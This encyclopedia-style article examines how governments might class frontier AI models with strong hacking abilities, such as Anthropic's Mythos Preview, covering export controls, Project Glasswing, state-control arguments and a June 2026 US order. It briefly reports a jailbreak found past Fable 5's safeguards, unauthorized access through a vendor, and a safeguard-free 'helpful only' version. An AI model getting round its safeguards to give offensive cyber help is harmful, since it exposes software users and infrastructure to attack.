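# Whether advanced AI models should be classed as strategic military or offensive cyber assets

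## The ways a government can class an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. In 2026 the best of them became so good at breaking into computer systems that governments had to ask whether to class them as weapons, controlled exports, state secrets or ordinary products. On April 7, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model up to then, and declined to put it on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the model, gives its hacking skills as the main reason.

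Anthropic instead shared the model with a group under the name Project Glasswing. The *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Its terms allowed only cybersecurity work. The aim was for the partners to find and repair holes in their own software before criminals or hostile states had models of similar strength.

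No law required Anthropic to restrict the model, and according to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published framework for handling catastrophic risks. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for ordinary customers and decided who could use it and for what purpose, roughly as an export-licensing office would. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis in the online law and security journal Just Security, describes European allies asking why a private American company was making decisions that so affected their national security. The US government, which had until then let companies choose their own safeguards, reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access. If that report is right, officials were already treating the model as something like a national asset, although no rule classed it as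 one.

### Flaws, weights and safeguards

Suppose a hospital's booking program reserves room for 100 characters of a patient's name but never checks the name's length. If someone types 5,000 characters, the surplus spills into the memory where the program keeps track of what to do next. The missing check is a vulnerability. An attacker who works out which characters to type so that the spillover makes the hospital's server run the attacker's commands has written an exploit. The flaw is a zero-day vulnerability as long as the program's maker doesn't know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it, and every hospital with the program is exposed. The repair, in this case a length check, is a patch. It helps only those who install it, which according to Just Security usually happens weeks to months after its release.

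Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of known vulnerabilities, according to Just Security, partly because writing a working exploit takes an expert a lot of time. Mythos Preview alarmed people because, according to Anthropic, it found zero-days in major operating systems and browsers and then exploited them, all on its own. Defenders also want the ability to exploit flaws, because trying to exploit a flaw is the surest way to learn whether it matters.

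An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, alter it and copy it again. Customers of the leading American companies normally don't get a copy. They send requests over the internet to a data centre, where the developer or a cloud company runs the model and returns the answer. The Glasswing partners also used Mythos Preview this way, through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and paid by the amount of text going in and out.

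The difference between online access to a model and a copy of its weights matters a great deal to a government that may want to withdraw access later. A developer can cut off a user of an online service, but nobody can cut off a copy of the weights. Anthropic has had reason to cut off users. Just Security notes that at least one group got into Mythos Preview without permission through one of the company's vendors. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the fact that developers lose control of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, once they publish them.

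Safeguards limit how much of a model's raw ability a user can reach. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, run separate filter programs (classifiers) that block harmful traffic, and monitor accounts for misuse. Whoever runs the model can adjust or remove these safeguards. Anthropic has a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview with no safeguards, which it used in some risk tests. According to an online summary of the system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*, the vetted partners had an intermediate setting in which classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block the exchange.

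Anthropic made better safeguards a condition of any wider release. The company wrote in its launch post, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, that it planned to try them first on a less risky model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, with some of the safeguards lifted. Two months after April 7, anyone could buy a model of the class that Anthropic had withheld, but safeguards limited what they could do with it.

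### Six classifications and their consequences

A government can place an AI model in at least six categories. Where the details depend on national law, the table follows American law, because American companies make the models in dispute.

| Classification | The developer | Foreign users | The armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon under the law of war | Takes on no new duty; the rules bind the state that fields the weapon | Keep whatever access they had, since these rules do not govern ordinary trade | Must check that the weapon is lawful before fielding it, and may direct it only at lawful targets |
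| Munition on an arms list (US Munitions List, run by the State Department) | Must register, and needs a licence before any foreign person receives the item or its technical data, foreign staff included | Lose access unless the State Department approves; embargoed countries such as China can expect refusal | Keep access, and can supply allies through government sales |
| Dual-use item on an export list (Commerce Control List, run by the Commerce Department) | Sells freely at home; needs a licence for certain countries, buyers, uses and foreign staff | Fare according to country: allies often need no licence, rivals mostly meet refusal | Notice little change |
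| Classified information | May share it only with cleared people in approved facilities, and so loses the open market | Get nothing, apart from governments with a sharing agreement | Get access for cleared personnel who need it |
| Strategic asset under state protection | Faces no fixed set of rules; may gain state help against theft and lose some say over customers, in the extreme case over ownership | Get access as a favour of foreign policy | Have first call on the capability |
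| Ordinary commercial product | Chooses customers, prices and safeguards within the general law | Buy wherever the developer sells | Buy under contract, on terms they negotiate |

Classing a model as a weapon under the law of war obliges a state to review it before use. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions imposes this duty on parties to the protocol. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons as a matter of its own policy. The classification does not restrict sales. Rifles, for example, are weapons when armies use them, but shops still sell them. A government that wants to keep a model from a rival therefore has to put it on an arms list or an export list, or keep it secret.

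Arms lists and dual-use lists both work through licences. Governments presume that an item on an arms list is military and that every foreign transfer needs permission, whereas they presume that trade in dual-use items is normal and single out the countries, buyers and uses that cause concern. A company with many foreign customers and engineers could lose much of its business if its model were put on an arms list, while a dual-use listing could mean a lot of paperwork.

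Classifying a model as secret fits poorly with current American law. The classification system covers information that the government owns or controls, or that someone has produced for it. A model that a company trained with its own money on rented or private computers does not obviously qualify. Nuclear weapons data are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts them no matter who produces them. Classification would also have made something like Project Glasswing close to impossible, because most of the volunteers and small firms that maintain much of the world's open-source software have no security clearance.

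"Strategic asset" is the loosest of the six. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, argue that advanced AI systems have already gone from commercial software to technologies "viewed as strategic national assets". Officials may well view them that way, but that view creates no duties and gives no agency any power. "Cyberweapon" and "dual-use" have also been used to describe a model without putting it on any list. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the model's hacking ability potentially the most destructive cyberweapon in history, and Anthropic calls the model's cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use".

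At the end of 2026, the American position is mostly the bottom row, with pieces of the others. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, comes close to the language of strategic assets. Its text in the Federal Register (2026) makes it US policy to protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from theft by adversaries and to cultivate the country's advanced AI capabilities. Under the heading of secure frontier model deployment, the order, formally titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), gives tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (the military's signals-intelligence service) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that, under the order, the government asks developers for a month of access to advanced models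 before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

Whether that amounts to licensing is disputed. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system, and complained in mid-October that it was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The government has both tightened and loosened export controls on models. In June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted the bar nearly three weeks later. In November it removed the entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, from the export control list. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of the new rule by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes this removal alongside much tighter controls on chips and on remote use of the data centres that run them.

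### What exactly the label attaches to

People who disagree about whether AI models are weapons often have different things in mind, and each can be right about the thing they mean. One person may be thinking of a file of weights without safeguards, held by a foreign intelligence service, while another is thinking of a website that helps a programmer fix a bug and refuses to write code for an attack.

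Controls on weights, such as ECCN 4E091, target copying and theft. ECCN 4E091 would have left foreign subscribers to an online model largely unaffected, because the weights stay in the data centre and only text crosses the border. The June order restricted access instead. Cody (2026) reports in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Controls on access can reach much further than controls on weights, and in this case the blanket shutdown also cut off the people the order was supposed to protect.

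A government that classes "the model" must decide which versions it means, because one training run yields early snapshots, a helpful-only version and a finished product with several possible levels of safeguards. A rule based on underlying capability would cover both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while a rule based on what users can get out of the system might cover only Mythos 5. The second rule would then depend on how well Fable 5's safeguards withstand attempts to get round them.

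Controls can also apply to a model's outputs, but a list of hacking tools that covers those outputs may not cover the model itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their export lists, has since 2013 listed certain systems and software "specially designed" to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. An attack platform written by a model could fall under that wording. The model probably would not, because nobody designed it specially for that purpose. Anthropic, for example, attributes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity to its general skill at understanding and modifying complex software.

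Rules on use interfere least with ordinary business. Project Glasswing had such a rule, which allowed partners to use the model only for software security. Use also matters a good deal under the law of armed conflict, since the same model can scan a bank's code for errors or help plan the sabotage of a power grid. But to police use, someone has to be able to see it. The developer can see how an online service is used, but nobody can see how downloaded weights are used, so a rule on their use works only as a threat of punishment afterwards.

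The US government has also classed the developer. In March 2026, a month before the Mythos announcement, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Just Security reports that several agencies were soon working around the ban to test Mythos Preview's defensive uses.

### "Super Intelligence" in American documents

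Recent US documents may use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump had begun making this substitution by September 23, when Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, examined the phrase and its original meaning. On September 29, Trump signed an order that requires executive agencies to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order's full text. Older regulations and contracts keep their wording.

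The official term "Super Intelligence" for now uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces. That definition covers, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans have set, which plausibly includes a spam filter. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system that outdoes humans at every conceivable task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warns that the two meanings could be confused. In the November export rule, "SI" model weights are the weights of AI models, regardless of capability.

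That could change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities of frontier systems. The law firm commentary *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) points out that only Congress can enact a new definition, and that a broader or narrower one could change which products fall under laws that use the current term. A narrower definition might separate frontier models from all other software, which American law does not now do. The campaign for the term "super intelligence" has also gone beyond the government's own paperwork. In late November, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make its use mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), but neither the White House nor the commission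 immediately gave details.

### The positions in dispute

People disagree about whether to class the strongest models as strategic weapons that the state should guard and direct, dual-use goods that should need an export licence, general-purpose tools that defenders need as widely as possible, or a shared danger that rival states should limit by agreement. Advocates of these four positions differ on how much the models add to what skilled attackers could already do, and whether any government can keep that ability from its rivals for long. They also disagree about how the law of armed conflict applies to a model, whether the developer or the military sets the terms of its use, and whether a given label would make war more likely.

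## The case that the strongest models are strategic weapons

Trump administration officials began calling frontier models weapons within weeks of the Mythos announcement. On May 14, 2026, Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, told a conference in Washington that Mythos would bring "revolutionary warfare". He also credited American AI companies with giving the United States a strategic advantage, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Three weeks later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put models such as Mythos in a category of "cyber weapons". Military Times reports that he said their makers had a responsibility to be careful with the models' "weaponization potential".

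On June 30, CIA director John Ratcliffe told an Amazon Web Services conference that he had discussed frontier models with the president's security and economic advisers, and that it would not be misplaced to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The news agency AFP, in a Straits Times article titled *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, interpreted the remark as a tacit defence of the June order against Anthropic's models. However, the CIA's published text of the speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), does not mention the order.

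Ratcliffe spent much of the speech on how the CIA could buy technology from private companies faster. He wants to complete most purchases within six months, down from three years or more, and he said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach. Governments don't buy nuclear warheads that way, so he was probably describing how much the models matter and leaving open who should hold them. Lyons and Michael also proposed modest remedies, and none of the three called for the state to take over the models. Lyons thought companies might take over parts of the military's cyber mission, and Michael backed the month of early government access in Trump's executive order of June 2.

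### From a hacking skill to state control

Writers outside the government have made the fuller argument. They say that the ability to attack power grids, banks and military networks once belonged to a few states, but is now contained in a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. They add that a lead of a few months may be decisive, and that private companies cannot protect the file from foreign spies. They conclude that the state should guard, direct or own the models.

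Naveen Krishnan, a Harvard cyber researcher and Navy Reserve intelligence officer, made the argument about copying in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (2026), published nine days after the Mythos announcement. States used to build their strongest hacking tools inside secret agencies, and it took years for others to get them through theft or leaks. In 2017, for example, the Shadow Brokers group leaked tools from the National Security Agency (NSA). Attackers used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, which shut down hospitals and crippled shipping companies, and Krishnan puts the damage at ten billion dollars. Mythos, by contrast, was part of a company's product plan. Anthropic estimated that others would match it within six to 18 months, and Krishnan expects it sooner.

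He worries that nearly anyone will then be able to coerce a government. The American cyber doctrine of persistent engagement assumes that rival states keep each other roughly in balance by breaking into each other's networks. But a criminal gang or a motivated amateur has little that the United States could break into in return.

The claim about power grids and water systems rests largely on the age of their software. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks told Goldstein that operators often leave such systems without updates for years, because an update could stop them working with other equipment or set off a chain of failures. There is less public evidence about military networks. Dnes.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports that Senator Mark Warner said Anthropic's newest model had found weaknesses in classified systems within hours. Citing The New York Times, the site adds that this happened in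 controlled security tests and involved no real attack on those systems.

In June 2024, almost two years before Mythos, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of months could decide a war. He was writing about superintelligence, which he expected to compress a century of technological progress into a few years and make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Nobody claims that Mythos can do this. A short lead in hacking could still matter, because a state that breaks into a rival's networks today can leave hidden access there and use it after the rival has caught up. The Cairo Review, in *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, mentions reports that the NSA was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which is useful for a spy agency but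 a much smaller advantage than the one Aschenbrenner described.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, as Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national programme, claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. Outsiders can't easily check this, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. But some of the companies' mistakes are visible. Goldstein recalls that Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of its code on March 31, though leaking program code is less serious than leaking weights.

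Aschenbrenner would want the state in charge even if no spy ever got into the AI companies. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government, and he doesn't trust company boards to prevent it. He writes that the companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them, referring to OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. He argues that the American state, in contrast, has courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders.

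*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a long review of his forecasts, uses this respect for old institutions to argue against him. It argues that someone who distrusts sudden change would keep several private companies working on AI and involve the state gradually, rather than rush the whole technology under one command. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that treating AI above all as a matter of national security is a choice, and a dangerous one, because great powers that thought this way have failed to deal with threats to everyone.

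Krishnan's fear is also in tension with Aschenbrenner's. If criminals and amateurs will have such models within 18 months whatever the US government does, then locking up the American ones gains little time and hampers the people who repair software. Custody makes sense only if it can preserve a lead. Goldstein calls Mythos a cyberweapon but still expects containment to fail. Instead of custody, Krishnan wants one senior official with the power to compel action across agencies. He also wants infrastructure operators, the government and the few companies with such models to have a duty to tell each other about flaws in real time. He cites as a precedent the aviation regulator's power to ground a whole fleet at once.

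### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Krishnan acknowledges that no zero-day has killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon. He bases the comparison on two other features of nuclear weapons: they let a state coerce others without first defeating them in battle, and their makers could not control how governments used them.

The most common objection concerns scarce material. A bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that nuclear controls worked because states could control both. The nearest equivalent for AI is the huge supply of chips and electricity needed to train a frontier model. This is also scarce and hard to hide, but running a finished model takes far less of it.

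Copying makes the gap wider. Soviet spies had the design of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test one until 1949, in large part because it first had to make the plutonium. A thief with a model's weights faces no such delay. Aschenbrenner thinks this supports his side, and writes that security alone is almost enough to require a government project. He has a point, but because models are so easy to copy, a single security failure would be permanent. Security also can't stop a rival from training a similar model independently. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built its R1 model on a fraction of the American labs' budgets.

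Aschenbrenner grants that AI has civilian uses but points out that nuclear technology did too, and that Boeing built bombers for the Air Force before using the technology for the 707 airliner. Governments can separate civilian from military nuclear technology, though, because ordinary reactor fuel is too dilute for a nuclear explosion and inspectors can monitor the plants that enrich it. Nobody can separate a model's defensive uses from its offensive ones in this way, because attackers and defenders need the same skill. Krishnan acknowledges this when he explains why Anthropic couldn't just give Mythos to every water utility. With AI, the civilian market also came first, so a state that reserved the strongest models for itself would take away something companies already sell.

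Nuclear and cyber attacks also differ in how visible they are, which weakens Krishnan's point about coercion. Everyone notices a nuclear explosion, but a good break-in can go unnoticed for months, and the victim may never be sure who did it. A nuclear power can also threaten to use a weapon without losing it, whereas a hacker who reveals a flaw to prove a threat gives the target a chance to patch it. Criminals do extort money, as the DarkSide gang did from Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, in 2021, but that is far less than making a state give up territory. Krishnan mentions scholars who hold that cyber capability rarely has decisive political effects, and replies that Mythos has made their view out of date. But his evidence is mostly about how quickly attackers can find flaws, with much less on what they could force a government to do.

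Victims can reverse much of the damage from a cyberattack. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled its whole computer network in about ten days. But patients can die when a hospital's systems fail, and a utility may need a year or more to replace a wrecked transformer. A country could suffer badly from many such attacks at once and still be far better off than after a nuclear war.

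Supporters of the weapons view have their best reply to the objection that AI models, unlike nuclear weapons, can be defended against. There is no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, while defenders can patch software and use the same models to find flaws first. Krishnan answers that they won't be fast enough. When he wrote, fewer than one percent of the flaws that Mythos had found had a patch. Defenders have to close every flaw because an attacker needs only one, and nobody can shut down a nuclear plant each time a new flaw turns up. He accepts that AI may favour defenders in the long run, so he is describing a dangerous period of uncertain length. MeriTalk reports that Nick Polk, a White House cybersecurity official who spoke at the same conference as Lyons, said strong identity checks remain worth having because attackers still have to get into a network before they can exploit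 its flaws.

The comparison is therefore a weak description of what the models can do. The case for state control can still be made without most of it, because a government might want to guard a model that spies could copy in an afternoon, even if the model could never destroy a city.

### Guarding, directing or owning the models

Under Aschenbrenner's security measures, researchers would go through extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in sealed facilities built for handling secrets, and have less freedom to leave. American security clearances normally go only to citizens, so the labs would have to keep many foreign researchers away from their best models. The state would also guard the data centres, which hold the model weights.

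The Project would be a state-led programme. Aschenbrenner expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site by 2027 or 2028, the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars. He compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not think the Project required literal nationalisation. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites a similar proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", meaning AI that matches people at most mental work.

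The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues from the political left that a few very rich men hold a "weapon of mass destruction" and that the public should take it from them without payment. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business. The act is poorly suited to this, because its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953 and the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February to use the act against Anthropic, but he wanted the company's technology on the Pentagon's terms and made no claim to the company itself. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, it is unclear whether the law allows even that, and the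 answer depends on exactly what the government demands.

Some people also support public ownership without basing their case on weapons. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if they fail financially. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take equity in AI companies, and Trump said in June that making the public a partner would be "a beautiful thing", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned against nationalisation and called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax", according to Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*.

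Nationalisation could also destroy the lead it is meant to protect. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that it would bring political favouritism and weaken competition between companies, some of which were little known a few years ago. The Cairo Review warns that a Chinese lab might likewise lose its best researchers and fall behind if the state seized it. It expects Beijing to leave most labs in private hands and steer them through computing resources, procurement and registration rules.

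*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by May 2026 many of his forecasts about computing and electricity had come true, but most of his political ones had not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The administration invoked the Manhattan Project in November 2025, when it launched the Genesis Mission to apply AI to science in the national laboratories, but it did not take over any AI company. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later, so he may still be right.

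After May, events moved somewhat closer to his position. In late June, OpenAI let the government vet customers for its GPT-5.6 model one by one, according to The Straits Times. The Cairo Review calls the wider trend "soft nationalization", in which the government first gains information about the labs' work, then influence over releases, and later secure facilities and priority access to capacity. It considers outright seizure a serious option only if those measures fail or a crisis occurs, such as a sudden Chinese breakthrough. Senator Marsha Blackburn has already included the phrase "potential nationalization" in a draft bill, which the Cairo Review interprets as early contingency planning.

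Washington has so far chosen to protect the companies and question them. On November 5 the Justice Department announced a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The same month Anthropic sold shares to the public, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. The sale would make a later takeover more expensive and more awkward. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and given it 120 days from October 4, until about February 1, 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton says a central priority is getting companies to report incidents promptly and repair the harm.

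## The case for export licences, and the American order of June 2026

A precise machine tool can cut turbine blades for airliners or parts for missiles, so American law treats it as a dual-use item, a good with both civilian and military uses. Its maker can sell it at home without a licence and ship it to most allies with little trouble, but needs a government licence to sell it to a Chinese aerospace company and may well be refused. Supporters of export licences want roughly the same treatment for frontier AI models, which can find security flaws in a bank's software for the bank or for a foreign intelligence service.

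The main weakness of full state control is that it would deny American models to the people who repair software. Licensing would avoid this because a licensing office can sort users into tiers. American companies could buy a model freely, allied governments and banks could buy it after a check, and buyers in China or Russia could expect refusal. The office could also require buyers to report misuse as a condition of the licence, and withdraw the licence from any buyer who passed the access on. None of this requires the government to own a company or move its researchers to a secret site.

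*After Mythos*, a playbook by Rosen and Covino published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, contains much of what such an office would need. They treat model weights as strategic assets and put China roughly seven to eight months behind the best American models. They favour arrangements like Project Glasswing, which give defenders a head start, as long as agencies pass on the defenders' findings in time for others to patch. They also want the director of national intelligence to draw up warning signs that a model is nearing a dangerous level of capability, and the government to settle in advance how it will respond, for example with stronger export controls. They don't propose licences or tiers for models, and much of what they ask of companies is voluntary, but a licensing office that followed their advice would know in advance which warning signs to look for.

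The office would also need a test for which models require a licence. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes an incremental-risk test, in which officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do something it couldn't already do with other tools, and a capability test, in which they ask only whether the model has the dangerous skill. The incremental test would keep licences rare, but officials would have to know what every competing model can do. The capability test would require licences for nearly every frontier model, but Hoefer expects officials to drift towards it because it is much easier to apply.

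He also makes the best argument for acting early, that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model is dangerous may wait too long. The argument clearly holds for weights and is weaker for an online service, although a customer who loses access still keeps the software flaws it has found. It also keeps the model's answers and can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

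### How American export law works

Most American controls on dual-use goods rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. Most controls start from the Commerce Control List, where each item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that indicates why the government controls it. The exporter then checks whether those reasons apply to the destination country, so the licence requirement for the same item can differ between Canada, India and China.

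Under these rules, if a firm in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on its own staff, the law treats that as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule exempts citizens and permanent residents, but an engineer on a temporary work visa counts as a foreign person.

Writing a new list entry is slow, so in urgent cases the bureau can send a company a confidential "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence for a particular item or transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, and public rules have often followed. Letters work well when officials already know which buyer they want to stop, but they are a bad way to set policy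 for an industry because other companies can't read them and so can't tell what would lead to their receiving one.

### A control on model weights that nobody enforced

The Biden administration used the slower method in its last week, when it published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025. The rule mostly concerned chips but also created an export classification, ECCN 4E091, for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the classification targeted "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. It did not cover open-weight models.

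A companion provision extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American technology. The bureau also told American cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if a US subsidiary of a foreign company wanted to train such a model and then take the weights. The full rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries, according to the risk-intelligence firm Kharon.

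As written, this was close to the middle position. Every developer could work out before training whether it would need a licence. But the threshold measured the size of the training run, which is only a rough guide to how well a model can hack. A smaller model trained well in programming could be more dangerous than a larger one trained for something else.

Companies were supposed to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, and the bureau's head, Jeffery Kessler, told his officials not to enforce it, as the law firm Akin Gump reports in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The administration said the rule stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier.

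The rule's text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies had to decide how far to follow a rule that the government had promised not to enforce. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General whether the May press release was itself legally a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed 4E091, the entry for model weights. The new rule restricts remote use of advanced chips but doesn't replace that entry.

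### The order of June 12

The Trump administration restricted an AI model by letter on June 12, 2026. The law firm analysis *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig) calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to vetted defenders in Project Glasswing.

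Security officials were already uneasy about who those defenders were. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications firm soon after the government asked. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

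The immediate trigger came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

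The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* describes a day of high-level discussions in which officials sought a voluntary takedown. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited only a "national security threat". The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) also reports the 90-minute deadline, attributing it to a person close to the company. Both accounts could be largely true if officials asked for a withdrawal without explaining their reasons in detail.

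Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before Anthropic provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Foreign persons included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

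Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend. They met Commerce officials on Monday, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. Lutnick first eased the controls on June 26, in a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He exempted Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained under the controls for another four days.

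| Date | Whom Commerce allowed | Who could use the models in practice |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Everyone; no licence needed | Fable 5: any customer. Mythos 5: vetted partners |
| June 12 | US citizens and permanent residents; foreign persons only with a licence | No customers |
| June 26 | Also the listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Listed organisations, as Anthropic restored their access to Mythos 5 |
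| June 30 | Everyone; no licence needed | Fable 5: customers worldwide from July 1. Mythos 5: a set of US organisations |

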